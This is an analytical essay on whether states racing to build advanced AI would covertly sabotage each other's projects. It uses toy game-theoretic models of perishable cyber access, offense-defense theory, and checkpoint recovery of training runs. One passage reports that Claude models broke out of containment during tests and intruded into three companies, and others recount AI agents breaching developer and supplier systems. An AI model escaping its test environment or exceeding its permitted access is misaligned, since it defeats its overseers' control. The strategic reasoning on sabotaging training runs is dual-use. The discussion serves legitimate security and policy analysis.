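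The idea of reciprocal fear comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who became a leading theorist of nuclear strategy. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side came to fear what the other feared, even if both sides were rational and understood their predicament.

Only an enemy attack can destroy missiles in their silos, so a government that worries about losing them is already worrying about a first strike. But a state that expects routine maintenance to end its cyber access can be in a great hurry to act while its rival feels safe.

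Sabotage also leaves the victim's own access intact. A ruined training run in California does nothing to the footholds that American intelligence has in Chinese networks, whereas a nuclear first strike would aim to destroy the weapons the victim could use to reply. The victim's access is in danger afterward, because the attacker expects a reply and so searches its own networks and removes footholds the victim would need.

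A state may do the same on mere warning of an attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* connects this to first strikes, since a warned defender can quickly defeat cyber capabilities. James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, and Richard Fontaine made a similar point in a 2017 report on the United States and Russia, quoted by Healey and Jervis (2020) in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*. They were concerned that combatants may strike early because they expect the adversary to reduce its vulnerability. This is use-it-or-lose-it pressure, but here the rival's fear threatens the access, so the two sides can make each other hurry.

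### A game with two saboteurs

A toy game with invented numbers shows how durable access must be for two such states to leave each other alone. Each state has access to the other's AI project. Sabotaging the rival is worth v = 3, and suffering sabotage costs c = 5. A state that strikes puts its own networks on alert, and the victim's access to them survives with probability q. If the victim still has access, it retaliates with sabotage. If both states wait, both get 0.

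Striking is therefore worth v − qc. If the rival strikes with probability p, waiting is worth p(qv − c), because the state that waits suffers the sabotage and may then be able to reply. Striking is better when p exceeds (qc − v)/(c − qv).

| q | Value of striking | Value of waiting if the rival is certain to strike | Striking pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | Never pays |
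| 0.9 | −1.5 | −2.3 | 0.652 |
| 0.8 | −1.0 | −2.6 | 0.385 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | −2.9 | 0.172 |
| 0.6 | 0.0 | −3.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 | Always pays |

When q is 1, there is crisis stability, meaning that a state gains no advantage by striking first even if it is sure its rival will strike. When q is 0.8, a state does best to wait unless it puts the chance of attack above 38.5 percent. When q is below 0.6, striking is the better choice even if the rival would have waited.

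The probability that access survives a deliberate search by people who expect an attack is q. It could be low even when monthly persistence (P), the chance that unused access survives ordinary changes and routine defense, is 0.99. No public data give a value for q.

Between 0.6 and 1, the game is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it can count on the other's. Below 0.6, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the race to build advanced AI as a trust dilemma, while RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models it as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both works concern the decision to race. For the decision to sabotage, the durability of access can determine which game applies, though Root's model of mutual sabotage assumed a Prisoner's Dilemma from the start.

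The formula also assumes that a state that decides to strike always strikes first. If both states may decide at the same moment, and each then has an even chance of striking first, the threshold at q = 0.8 rises from 0.385 to 0.556. The limits at 0.6 and 1 do not change.

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that the ease of sabotage on both sides "stabilizes the strategic landscape" as soon as states recognize their situation. But that claim is about deterring states from building superintelligence. In the game, only the prospect of retaliation deters them from sabotage. Barnett and Scher write that stability under threats of sabotage requires each side to have enough visibility and enough capability to sabotage, and that states could increase both. The game implies that only capability that still works once the rival is on alert would help.

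Schelling similarly argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that nuclear forces able to survive an attack reduce the danger of preemptive strikes and of strikes caused by false alarms.

### Searching without striking

A state that fears sabotage can search its own networks instead of attacking. At q = 0.8, a quiet search removes the rival's access one time in five. This raises the value of waiting from −2.6p to −2.08p and the threshold for striking from 0.385 to 0.48.

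But a state planning to strike would also search first, to weaken its rival's reply. A rival that notices the search has to consider both explanations, and it knows it is about to lose its own access. If this makes it more likely to strike, the search may do more harm than good. With these numbers, searching is better than doing nothing only if it raises p by less than a quarter, for example from 0.30 to below 0.375.

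The danger is greatest while the search is under way. Once both states have cleared their networks, neither can sabotage the other until it breaks in again. Perishable access is therefore most destabilizing when a search takes long enough for the rival to notice it and act. A developer that could replace its credentials and isolate its training cluster within an hour would leave the rival almost no time to react.

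### How fear multiplies

In the game so far, each state knows exactly what the other stands to gain. Real governments don't know this, and that uncertainty is enough to produce Schelling's multiplier. Suppose each government's gain from sabotage is equally likely to be any value from 1 to 5, only that government knows its own gain, and q is 0.8.

If a government would gain more than 4 from sabotage, it strikes even when it expects its rival to wait, so each side starts with a 25 percent chance of facing such a rival. That risk makes striking worthwhile for any government that would gain more than about 3.4, which raises the chance to 39 percent. Each further round of reasoning raises it again, to 51, 63 and 83 percent, and then to certainty. Every government ends up striking, including those that would gain almost nothing from the sabotage itself.

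If q is 0.95, the same reasoning starts at 6 percent and settles at about 7. Contained fear changes abruptly to certain attack when q falls to about 0.85, or about 0.77 if simultaneous attackers have an even chance of being first. Two governments could therefore live with hidden footholds in each other's networks for years, until a modest improvement in their ability to remove them made the arrangement unsafe. These figures depend on the invented range of gains, and the reasoning requires governments to think several steps ahead, which they may not do in a hurry.

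### Sabotage that the victim doesn't recognize

A victim can reply only if it realizes its project was sabotaged and identifies the right state. Let d be the chance that it does both. Striking is then worth v − dqc. Even if access is perfectly durable (q = 1), striking is worth 0.5 when d is 0.5, which makes it better than waiting even if the rival would have waited. With these payoffs, the overall chance of a reply, dq, has to be at least 0.6 to deter a strike. At q = 0.8, the victim would have to recognize the sabotage and identify its author three times out of four.

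Routine maintenance also weakens the reply. If the rival's access has a 70 percent chance of still working when the strike comes, and an 80 percent chance of surviving the alert, the chance of a reply is 56 percent, which slightly favors striking. The same rebuild that makes one state hurry may therefore embolden the other, if it suspects that its rival has lost access. It usually has to guess, because a state that knew about a foothold in its network would probably have removed it or be watching it.

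Secrecy makes sabotage more tempting, but it also makes one side's fear less likely to spread to the other. If a developer blames bad luck for a failed training run, its government has no reason to go on alert or strike back. Two states could secretly spoil each other's work for years without a crisis, much as two intelligence services spy on each other.

That calm might end badly if one of them discovered the whole campaign at once. Healey and Jervis describe how governments that catch a rival at two operations and suspect it of a third retaliate for all three, with less restraint than before.

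### What a discovered foothold means

A foothold that lets a spy read engineers' messages may also let a saboteur alter their code, an ambiguity Ben Buchanan examines in his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. A state that wants warning of an attack has to break into its rival's networks, and a rival that finds the intrusion may think the state is preparing to attack. As Healey and Jervis recount Buchanan's argument, the rival then becomes more secretive and breaks into more networks itself, so the state that began out of caution feels it needs to spy even more intrusively. They add that the rival may be right to be suspicious, because a state can turn access obtained for warning into access for attack.

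MAIM would produce many such discoveries, since its first step is espionage on AI projects. But if everyone expects spying, a foothold reveals little about intentions. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is planning sabotage, then finds the rival's foothold at its own leading AI developer. A rival planning sabotage would certainly have one. If a rival that was only spying would have one with probability 0.8, the discovery should raise the government's estimate only to 24 percent. If that probability is 0.2 instead, the estimate should rise to 56 percent, well above the 38.5 percent above which striking is the better choice when q is 0.8.

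Where defenders find the foothold therefore matters a great deal. Spies have obvious reasons to be in an email system, but fewer to be in the controls of a data center's cooling equipment.

A government can adjust how easily it becomes alarmed, but it cannot avoid mistakes altogether. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes a radar warning system that may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more on the system can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, a rule that makes one rarer usually makes the other more common. A security team that treats every intruder as a saboteur will rarely miss a real attack but will often alarm its government without cause.

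Secrecy within governments makes these judgments worse. Healey and Jervis estimate that of the roughly 1.2 million Americans with top-secret clearance, probably only a few dozen know everything the United States and a particular adversary are doing to each other in cyberspace. An official who sees a new Chinese foothold may not know that it followed an American operation the month before. A government also has difficulty judging whether its AI project has given a rival cause to attack, since, as Mazarr points out, there is no obvious threshold of AI progress for launching such an attack.

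Removing the foothold can increase the rival's fear. The blog post *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes Schelling on a paradox he credits to the physicist Leo Szilard. A state might want to give foreign spies immunity, because they may be the only people who can persuade the enemy that the state isn't preparing a surprise attack. By this reasoning, a developer that expels every intruder also leaves the rival's government guessing about what is happening inside.

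### Calm periods and acute crises

Discovered footholds have not regularly led to war over the past thirty years. Healey and Jervis, who are usually pessimists, accept that cyber operations had generally calmed disputes between states up to 2020. No state had answered another's cyberattack with military force. In June 2019, after Iran had attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Donald Trump called off airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people. He still allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems, and Iran did not respond violently. Healey and Jervis call this effect "pressure release". The same could happen with AI if a government alarmed by a rival's project covertly sabotaged it instead of bombing the data center.

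They expect the calming effect to depend on the situation, and describe three ways in which it could fail:

- **Spark:** Cyber operations grow more aggressive until one of them causes a crisis.
- **Pull Out the Big Guns:** A crisis with some other cause makes governments accept cyberattacks that they would normally consider too risky.
- **Escalation Inversion:** When war seems near, the apparent advantage of going first tempts governments to attack early, so the capabilities that usually dampen a crisis begin to accelerate it.

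Perishable access matters most to the escalation inversion. Healey and Jervis write that the short shelf life of cyber capabilities may force "use-or-lose choices" on a state whose adversary expects a conflict. They compare this to Japan's position in 1941, when it had torpedoes that worked in shallow harbors and good reason to use them before the United States learned of them. They think it matters little whether a cyberattack would really be so effective, because governments will act on their belief that it would be.

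The Cold War had safeguards that cyber conflict lacks. Each side could detect a missile launch, and each knew that enough of its own forces would survive to retaliate. A government can't watch a rival's hackers prepare an attack, and it often can't be sure that its own access to the rival's networks still works. Many cyber operators are also under looser control than missile crews were, so one of them might start a conflict that neither government wanted.

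The evidence for pressure release comes from many real disputes, while the case for the escalation inversion rests mainly on theory and officials' opinions. Russia launched the Viasat cyberattack at the very start of a war, an hour before invading Ukraine, but it had already decided to invade, so the attack did not turn a crisis into a war. In the wargame with a perishable exploit, players used the exploit much more often as the crisis worsened, which fits the escalation inversion but could equally reflect the higher stakes. The historian Lawrence Freedman, whom Healey and Jervis also cite, doubts that a surprise cyberattack would bring lasting political gain, because the victim could still respond with ordinary military force.

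A crisis unrelated to AI could prompt a government to sabotage a rival's AI project. Suppose China and the United States came close to war over Taiwan. American AI developers would probably search their networks and restrict access, and a Chinese government that had hoped to keep its footholds in reserve for years would expect to lose them within days. If it already had a preventive reason to delay American AI, it might act then, even though sabotaging a training run would do little to help it in the crisis. The American government would then see an attack on a major company when the two countries were already close to war. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that defenders may need only a few successes if these delay attackers until a crisis is over. Developers therefore have good reason to take such precautions, and attackers have good reason to act before they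 do.

### Beliefs about the rival's AI

The preventive motive in that example has causes of its own. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study when the race to build AGI might lead a state to attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter, lists the four variables in their framework:

1. what kind of change in relative power the state expects
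2. how well each way of stopping the rival would work
3. what each of these would cost
4. whether leaders think that the rival is bound to fight them, or to make excessive demands once it has grown stronger

They think the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark infers that much depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", or convinced that the technology will be that powerful. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the military, rivals may feel they still have time to catch up.

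The lifetime of cyber access affects the second of the four variables, though it isn't one of them itself. A government may have a method that would work this month but probably won't next year. If it also believes that the balance of power is about to shift permanently, perishable access gives it a deadline for a preventive attack. Otherwise, the prospect of losing access gives it little reason to attack. Perishability therefore seems more likely to affect when a government carries out an attack it already wants than to make it want one.

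Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely in absolute terms. A later version of their work, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that conclusion and the finding that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. That finding is in tension with MAIM, which predicts that the states that are behind will sabotage the leader. However, their findings concern war and other preventive military action, and a government that would never bomb a rival might still sabotage its training run.

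The toy game also suggests that the two sides would have different motives. Suppose the state that is behind gains 5 by sabotaging the leader and loses only 2 if the leader sabotages its weaker project, while the leader gains 1 by sabotaging its rival and loses 8 if it is sabotaged. Let q be 0.8 for both. Striking is worth 3.4 to the state that is behind, so no reply in kind can deter it. Striking is worth −5.4 to the leader, so it has little wish to sabotage anyone. But waiting for a certain attack is worth −7.2, so the leader strikes first if it puts the chance of attack above 75 percent. The state that is behind acts preventively and the leader acts preemptively, though a third country might see only two states sabotaging each other.

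### Replies to the argument

A state that loses its foothold after an attack can try to break in again, and the prospect of a delayed reply may deter the attacker. If the state regains access with probability R, the chance of a reply rises from q to q + (1 − q)R. At q = 0.5, an R of 0.3 raises the chance of a reply to 0.65 and lowers the value of striking from 0.5 to −0.25, so striking is no longer worthwhile against a rival that would have waited. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* expects AI to reduce use-it-or-lose-it pressure in this way, by making access quicker to obtain.

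But a late reply may do less damage, particularly if the attacker's own AI project has finished its most important work by then. If a reply through new access is worth only half as much as an immediate one, the attacker again gains slightly from striking (0.125). Replenishing access restores stability only if it is fast compared with the projects' progress.

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyber operations are poor tools of escalation. As Healey and Jervis summarize the argument, the capabilities may not be ready when a sudden crisis begins, their effects are uncertain and often limited, and using them reveals vulnerabilities the victim can then close. Healey and Jervis answer that governments in an acute crisis will care less about these drawbacks and use what they have.

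In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that cyber penetration of military systems could be "a mild force for peace" if it is roughly symmetrical, because it makes starting any operation riskier. When each side has penetrated the other's systems, neither can be confident that a complex operation will work. If something fails, a side may not know whether its rival interfered or its own equipment was at fault. Fearon is writing about conventional military operations, but his argument may also apply to covert sabotage, which is complex too and may be run from computers that have intruders in them.

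"Mild" seems the right word. If every act of sabotage in the toy game, including the replies, works with the same probability, then lowering that probability shrinks the gains and losses together and leaves each state's best choice the same. Uncertainty discourages a strike only if the attempt also brings the attacker some harm that doesn't shrink, such as the diplomatic harm of exposure. Suppose this harm is 0.4 and q is 0.5. Striking is worth 0.1 if sabotage always works, but −0.05 if it works 70 percent of the time.

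Fearon's argument also depends on symmetry. He warns that a state whose AI could find all of its adversary's exploits and disable the adversary's command systems at the same time might gain a large advantage, at least for a while. Judging by the game, the weaker side would be in a hurry too. Suppose one state searches its networks so well that its rival's access has only a 0.3 probability of surviving an alert, while its own access to the rival has a 0.9 probability. The stronger state gains 1.5 by striking, whatever the rival intends. The weaker state expects this, so it must choose between striking first, worth −1.5, and waiting to be hit, worth −4.1. Schelling likewise warned, in the passage the blog post quotes, that too great a capacity for surprise may provoke the enemy to strike first.

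## Whether sabotaging an AI project is easier than defending it

In the toy game, sabotage always worked. A real saboteur has to get into the rival's network, have some effect there, and delay the project long enough to matter. Premise 4, that sabotage is easier than defense, treats these steps as one task, but a developer that is bad at keeping intruders out may still recover well from what they do.

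### Cheap attacks and early attacks

Andrew Lohn's review, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, credits Robert Jervis with founding the theory of offense and defense in 1978. Jervis asked how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether a state with given forces does better to strike first or to wait. A common rule of thumb for land warfare is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Many analysts believe attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, though Lohn finds no consensus.

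Offense can be dominant even when striking first brings no advantage. For example, no country can reliably defend its cities against submarine-launched missiles, but launching first gains little if the enemy's submarines survive to retaliate. The toy game gives a similar result when q, the chance that the victim's access survives the attacker's alert, is 1.

A state can also gain by striking first when defense is cheaper than attack. Suppose two states each spend $50 million on a route into the other's AI project, and either could have kept the other out for $5 million. Neither can recover the money it spent, and each may lose its route as soon as the other goes on alert. If q is 0.5, each state does better in the toy game by striking, even against a rival that would have waited.

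Perishable access can therefore make states hurry even though it makes sabotage more expensive. Suppose a complete route into a developer's network costs $2 million, and the state replaces it whenever it fails. If monthly persistence (P) is 0.95, the state loses the route in one month out of 20, so keeping one open costs $100,000 a month on average. If P falls to 0.6, the average rises to $800,000. A P of 0.6 was also low enough to favor acting at once in the example of a four- or six-month delay.

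The defender may need very little effort to end an attacker's access. A vendor writes a patch once, and thousands of customers can install it without knowing anyone was exploiting the flaw. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer points out in Lawfare that a cyber operation has to stay hidden at least until it takes effect, because once victims discover it, they can revoke credentials, patch the flaws and remove the malware.

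Premise 1 therefore counts against premise 4 unless attackers have some other advantage, and they do. They may need only a few flaws, but the developer doesn't know which ones they hold, so it would have to close all of them to be safe. If its software has 5,000 flaws and each patch costs $10,000 to write and install, that would cost $50 million.

### Getting in

Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that closes a million likely ways into a system, and a weaker attacking AI that finds only a thousand. The attacker succeeds if the defender missed any one of those thousand. Even if each has a 99.9 percent chance of being closed, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is still open.

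Most networks have several barriers, though. If the attacker needs a gap like this at each of four barriers, its chance of success falls to 16 percent. Over ten independent campaigns, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 82 percent, provided that the failures don't alert the defender. Lohn also considers a case less favorable to the attacker, in which the better AI finds everything the weaker one finds and leaves no gap.

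Suppliers add entry points that the developer doesn't control. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, as Chowdhary reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). Cathedral was testing the systems under Anthropic's program for outside researchers. The agents got in through other companies' software for tasks such as sales and human resources, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. They did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

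Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to Anthropic's account in Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed repairs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

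Cathedral described the findings as a wake-up call for American companies, while Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and breaking the program's rules. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

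A saboteur could have used this access mainly to learn about the target. Messages between engineers can reveal who runs a training cluster and what they are worried about, but reading them doesn't alter a training run. However, Cathedral says it minimized its access to data, so the test doesn't show how far a hostile intelligence service could have gone, or how long a more careful one could have stayed.

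Outsiders have sometimes gained access to source code. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a break-in at the service where OpenAI's programmers store code. The same month, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into the company. A saboteur would still have to change the code without the programmers noticing, which is harder than reading it.

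Lohn notes that insiders need less technical skill than outsiders to sabotage systems or code. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room for executives. Contractors can also be a weak point. In April, outsiders claimed to have gained access to Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was restricting it. One expert quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said they had needed only a contractor, a pattern in web addresses and a guess.

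Government networks may be no safer. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June 2026 that an AI tool had broken into almost all of America's classified systems "not in weeks but in hours". He attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

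Some victims don't notice an intrusion. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three companies during Anthropic's own tests, and that two of the three were unaware of it. These cases involve different systems and levels of defense, so they don't give a success rate for attacks on AI developers. But they make it likely that a capable, persistent state will get into some part of a major developer's network.

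### Causing an effect

Once inside, a saboteur can choose what to damage. Lohn lists stealing data, poisoning a model and flipping a circuit breaker among an attacker's options, and the defender has to guard against all of them at once. An AI project has many targets, including the training data, the code, the cluster, and the power and cooling equipment.

Large training runs also have enough accidental faults to hide some sabotage. Suppose one of a run's 200 faults is deliberate, and a test for tampering catches deliberate faults 90 percent of the time but also flags 5 percent of innocent ones. The developer can expect about ten false alarms, so even when the test catches the sabotage, only about one alarm in 11 is real. A tired team might stop taking the alarms seriously. But if the run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, investigating all 11 would be worth the expense.

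Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, makes the best-known case against the view that cyberspace favors offense. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, she proposes comparing the net benefit of attack with that of defense. Complex software favors attackers because it has more flaws than anyone can find and patch, but well-run organizations can offset this by checking code before release, scanning continually and updating promptly. Slayton attributes most of the attackers' apparent advantage to defenders' poor management and attackers' simpler goals.

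Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, which she estimates cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. The largest expense was intelligence. The attackers had to know how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges, and engineers usually pass on such knowledge in person rather than storing it on a computer. Brandon Valeriano, reviewing Slayton's work for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, contrasts this "enormous" operation with the "rather cheap" security measures at Natanz.

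Nobody outside the governments involved knows the real costs. Lohn has found that cost estimates for offensive cyber operations in general vary by a factor of a million. Slayton's figure of three months for the delay is also half of Axelrod and Iliev's estimate. The attackers may still have spent more than Iran, since they built a replica of the plant, while Iran mostly had to repair and replace centrifuges.

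As with a centrifuge plant, a saboteur who wants to weaken a model during training without the developer noticing needs to know which changes would do lasting harm and which the engineers would catch in their next test. The engineers have never written some of this down. But AI developers do most of their work on computers, where an intruder can read their code, test results and discussions about problems with a run, so the intelligence may cost less to gather than it did for Natanz. Slayton's comparison applies more directly to power and cooling equipment.

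Slayton also argues that costs alone don't settle the question. Both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at far more than they spent on attacking or defending it, so a determined government might be willing to spend more than its opponent. Governments that expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power would care even less about cost, whether they were attacking or defending. Premise 4 then depends less on which side spends more than on what each can achieve by spending heavily.

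*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) describes a tradeoff in cyber operations, which need speed, intensity (how much damage they do) and control over their effects. A gain in one tends to reduce the other two, and spending heavily may not change that. An attacker that hurries has less time to study the system, so it may do little damage or cause effects it didn't intend. Maschmeyer's evidence comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, including five major Russian operations that he discusses in the Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*.

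The tradeoff is worst for the sabotage that premise 2 predicts, which needs speed because the state is about to lose its access, intensity to cause a delay of several months, and control to keep the damage secret. In the earlier example, acting at once delayed the rival by four months and waiting could delay it by six, so the state did better to act at once when P was 0.5. If haste reduces the effect by a third, acting now gives an expected delay of only about 2.7 months, while waiting still gives 3. The state should then wait unless P is below 0.44. Maschmeyer (2022) similarly argues that cyber operations in general become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

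Healey (2022) objects that this assessment of cyber operations ignores several key factors. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, argues that US Cyber Command is slow because the organization it inherited from the National Security Agency values patience over speed. As a result, operations that could help within hours take weeks or months. A reformed command, or one with capable AI agents, might therefore be faster without losing as much control. States can also do the slow work years ahead, as the United States did for Nitro Zeus. Preparing early works less well against an AI developer, whose training systems may have changed by the time the state wants to act.

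*Against racing to AGI* points out that severe, targeted cyberattacks are rare, which also favors the defender. But a saboteur may not need to cause severe damage if a small error can spoil a long computation. Many intruders could probably cause crude disruption. Causing serious damage that is hard to recognize is much more difficult, and harder still for a saboteur in a hurry.

### How AI shifts the balance

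More capable AI will affect both sabotage and defense. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favors offense, nine that it favors defense, and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict, then considered how AI might affect each. Lohn identified 44 likely effects and concluded that AI helps attackers in some respects, helps defenders in others, and leaves some things unchanged.

Several of these effects are unusually strong for an AI developer. Its defenders can run large models on their own computers and have them read every log. An intruder has to run a small model on the victim's machines or send data out to a larger one, and either may reveal the intrusion. Few organizations have as much computing power available for defense as a leading AI developer, although using it for security leaves less for research.

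Expert AI could also help small organizations defend themselves as well as large ones do. Many of a developer's suppliers are much smaller, so this could close the kind of route that Cathedral used. But AI also lets companies write more software, which gives attackers more code to search for flaws. And if a developer hands its engineers' work to AI agents, intruders may be able to manipulate those agents in ways that wouldn't work on a person.

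It is hard to judge whether greater speed would help saboteurs or defenders more. AI could cut an intrusion from months to days, but that won't help much if the saboteur still has to wait for a particular stage of training or for an insider to gain someone's trust. Defenders may gain more because they often install patches much later than they could, though a hasty repair can interrupt the training run they are trying to protect.

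Lohn also mentions the common belief that the best attackers will get into any target given enough time. This suggests that expert AI attackers would often beat equally expert AI defenders. Defenders could prevent this if they found nearly all the flaws, or replaced vulnerable software with programs they can prove secure. Until then, the developer's best protection may be its ability to recover from sabotage.

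### Causing a delay that matters

Bellovin argues in *The Economics of Cyberwar* that fast recovery is an acceptable substitute for strong defense in systems where people can correct the damage, such as the financial system. A training run may be another such system, because developers can restart it from checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model.

Suppose a training run takes 100 days, the developer saves a checkpoint every five days, and a saboteur begins corrupting the model on day 42. The last uncorrupted checkpoint is from day 40, so the amount of training lost depends almost entirely on when the developer notices the corruption.

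| When the developer notices | Where it can restart | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Day 43 | Day 40 | 3 days |
| Day 60 | Day 40 | 20 days |
| Day 100, if it can tell when the fault began | Day 40 | 60 days |
| Day 100, if it can't trust any checkpoint | The beginning | 100 days |

A developer that detects a fault during training loses only the time since the last sound checkpoint, plus any time for repairs, but one that misses it can lose the whole run. More frequent checkpoints help very little with an undetected fault, because most of them will contain it. Old checkpoints are more useful, if the saboteur can't alter them too.

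The developer's tests don't have to be very good if it repeats them. A daily test with a 10 percent chance of catching the fault would take ten days on average to catch it, for a total loss of about 12 days. The chance of missing the fault for the rest of the run would be only about 0.2 percent. But this assumes that the tests' results are independent, and a test that can't detect a certain kind of fault today probably won't detect it tomorrow. If there is a 20 percent chance that the tests can't detect this fault at all, and the developer then loses the whole run, the expected loss rises to about 30 days, two thirds of which comes from the case where the tests can't detect the fault.

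Rerunning parts of the training can reveal sabotage that other checks miss. The developer could pick five days of training at random, repeat them on separate machines and compare the results, which would add about 5 percent to the computing bill. A saboteur who interfered every day from day 42 onward would have only about a 1 percent chance of escaping all five comparisons, but one who interfered on a single day would have a 95 percent chance. The reruns also need clean copies of the software and data, since corrupted code would reproduce the same fault. The developer must also distinguish tampering from the small differences that can arise when many processors work together.

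A spare cluster would let training resume while investigators examined the original one. If both clusters then split the work evenly, the developer could make up 12 days of lost training in six. Few developers would leave that much hardware idle, but they could take it from less urgent projects. The spare cluster would not help if it ran the same corrupted software.

Even the loss of a whole run may not delay a project enough. Delaney's version of MAIM requires attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 100-day run is little more than half of that, so the saboteur would have to strike again. Suppose each attack delays the developer by 30 days, the access survives each use with probability S, and the saboteur cannot replace it once it is lost. The expected total delay is then 30/(1 − S) days, which is only 60 days if S is 0.5. To reach 180 days, S would have to be about 0.83,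 even though every failed run gives the developer more reason to look for an intruder.

Shorter delays can sometimes be enough. A rival two months ahead could lose its lead if a 100-day training run were ruined, though one a year ahead would probably keep it. A state might also want only a few weeks to finish its own system or negotiate.

Physical equipment is harder to restore than a model, which a developer can reload from a checkpoint. Damage to power or cooling systems, such as a burned-out electrical transformer, could therefore cause longer delays than corrupting a model, especially for a developer with no second site. Such damage would also be harder to pass off as an ordinary training fault, and causing it requires the kind of engineering knowledge that made Stuxnet expensive.

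Of the three tasks, only getting in clearly favors the attacker. Causing an effect favors the attacker if any disruption will do, but not if the damage has to be both serious and secret. Causing a long delay favors a developer that tests its runs and protects its old checkpoints, though a careless developer could lose that advantage. If a state had an 80 percent chance of getting in, a 40 percent chance of then doing hidden damage, and a 20 percent chance of that damage delaying the rival by six months, the whole operation would succeed about 6 percent of the time.

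A government that feared the rival's project enough might attempt sabotage despite poor odds. If it valued a six-month delay at $50 billion, a 6 percent chance of causing one would be worth about $3 billion, probably much more than the operation would cost. Sabotage can therefore be tempting even when defense has the advantage, unless the government expects serious consequences if it is caught.

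## Covert sabotage between states that can strike each other physically

The most serious consequence a rival could threaten is a physical attack. China and the United States both have missiles that can reach the other's data centers, and neither can count on stopping them all. According to premise 5, this mutual vulnerability does not restrain covert sabotage. That could be wrong, since a state that might lose its own data centers has good reason to be careful. But the vulnerability could also encourage sabotage, if each government is so sure the other will avoid a ruinous exchange of strikes that small attacks look safe.

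### The stability–instability paradox

If two states are both certain that a nuclear war would destroy them, neither will start one or want a minor dispute to grow into one. Each can therefore raid across the border or arm the other's rebels and expect the other to put up with it. Cold War strategists called this the stability–instability paradox. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent troops into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir. India fought to expel them but ordered its air force not to cross the line dividing the region.

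A small attack is safe for the attacker only if it is unlikely to escalate. If a border raid had a substantial chance of ending in nuclear war, fear of that war would deter the raid too. Nuclear missiles can therefore allow covert sabotage or deter it, depending on how likely the victim is to use them in response.

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, expect that a government can limit how much damage others will dare to do by saying it may answer a cyberattack with military force. They don't expect this threat to be credible against minor attacks, which are by far the most common. Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, use the term "cross-domain deterrence" for threats of one kind meant to prevent actions of another kind.

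States may also be less physically vulnerable than premise 5 assumes. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that MAIM's threats were credible, partly because, as Mazarr later put it, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If so, a threat to destroy the rival's whole AI sector is a threat of nuclear war, and few governments would believe that a rival would start one over a spoiled training run. A threat to hit one or two large data centers is more credible, but the rival could more easily survive such a strike.

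### What the threat of missiles can deter

Suppose a state values sabotage at 3 and the loss from a missile strike on its own data centers at 100. A 3 percent chance of a strike would cancel the gain. If the victim would identify the saboteur 30 percent of the time and would then strike half the time, the chance of a strike is 15 percent, and the state should hold back even though it would probably get away with the sabotage. If the victim would strike only one time in 20 after identifying the saboteur, the chance falls to 1.5 percent and sabotage is worthwhile. Secrecy therefore doesn't defeat deterrence unless the victim is also reluctant to strike.

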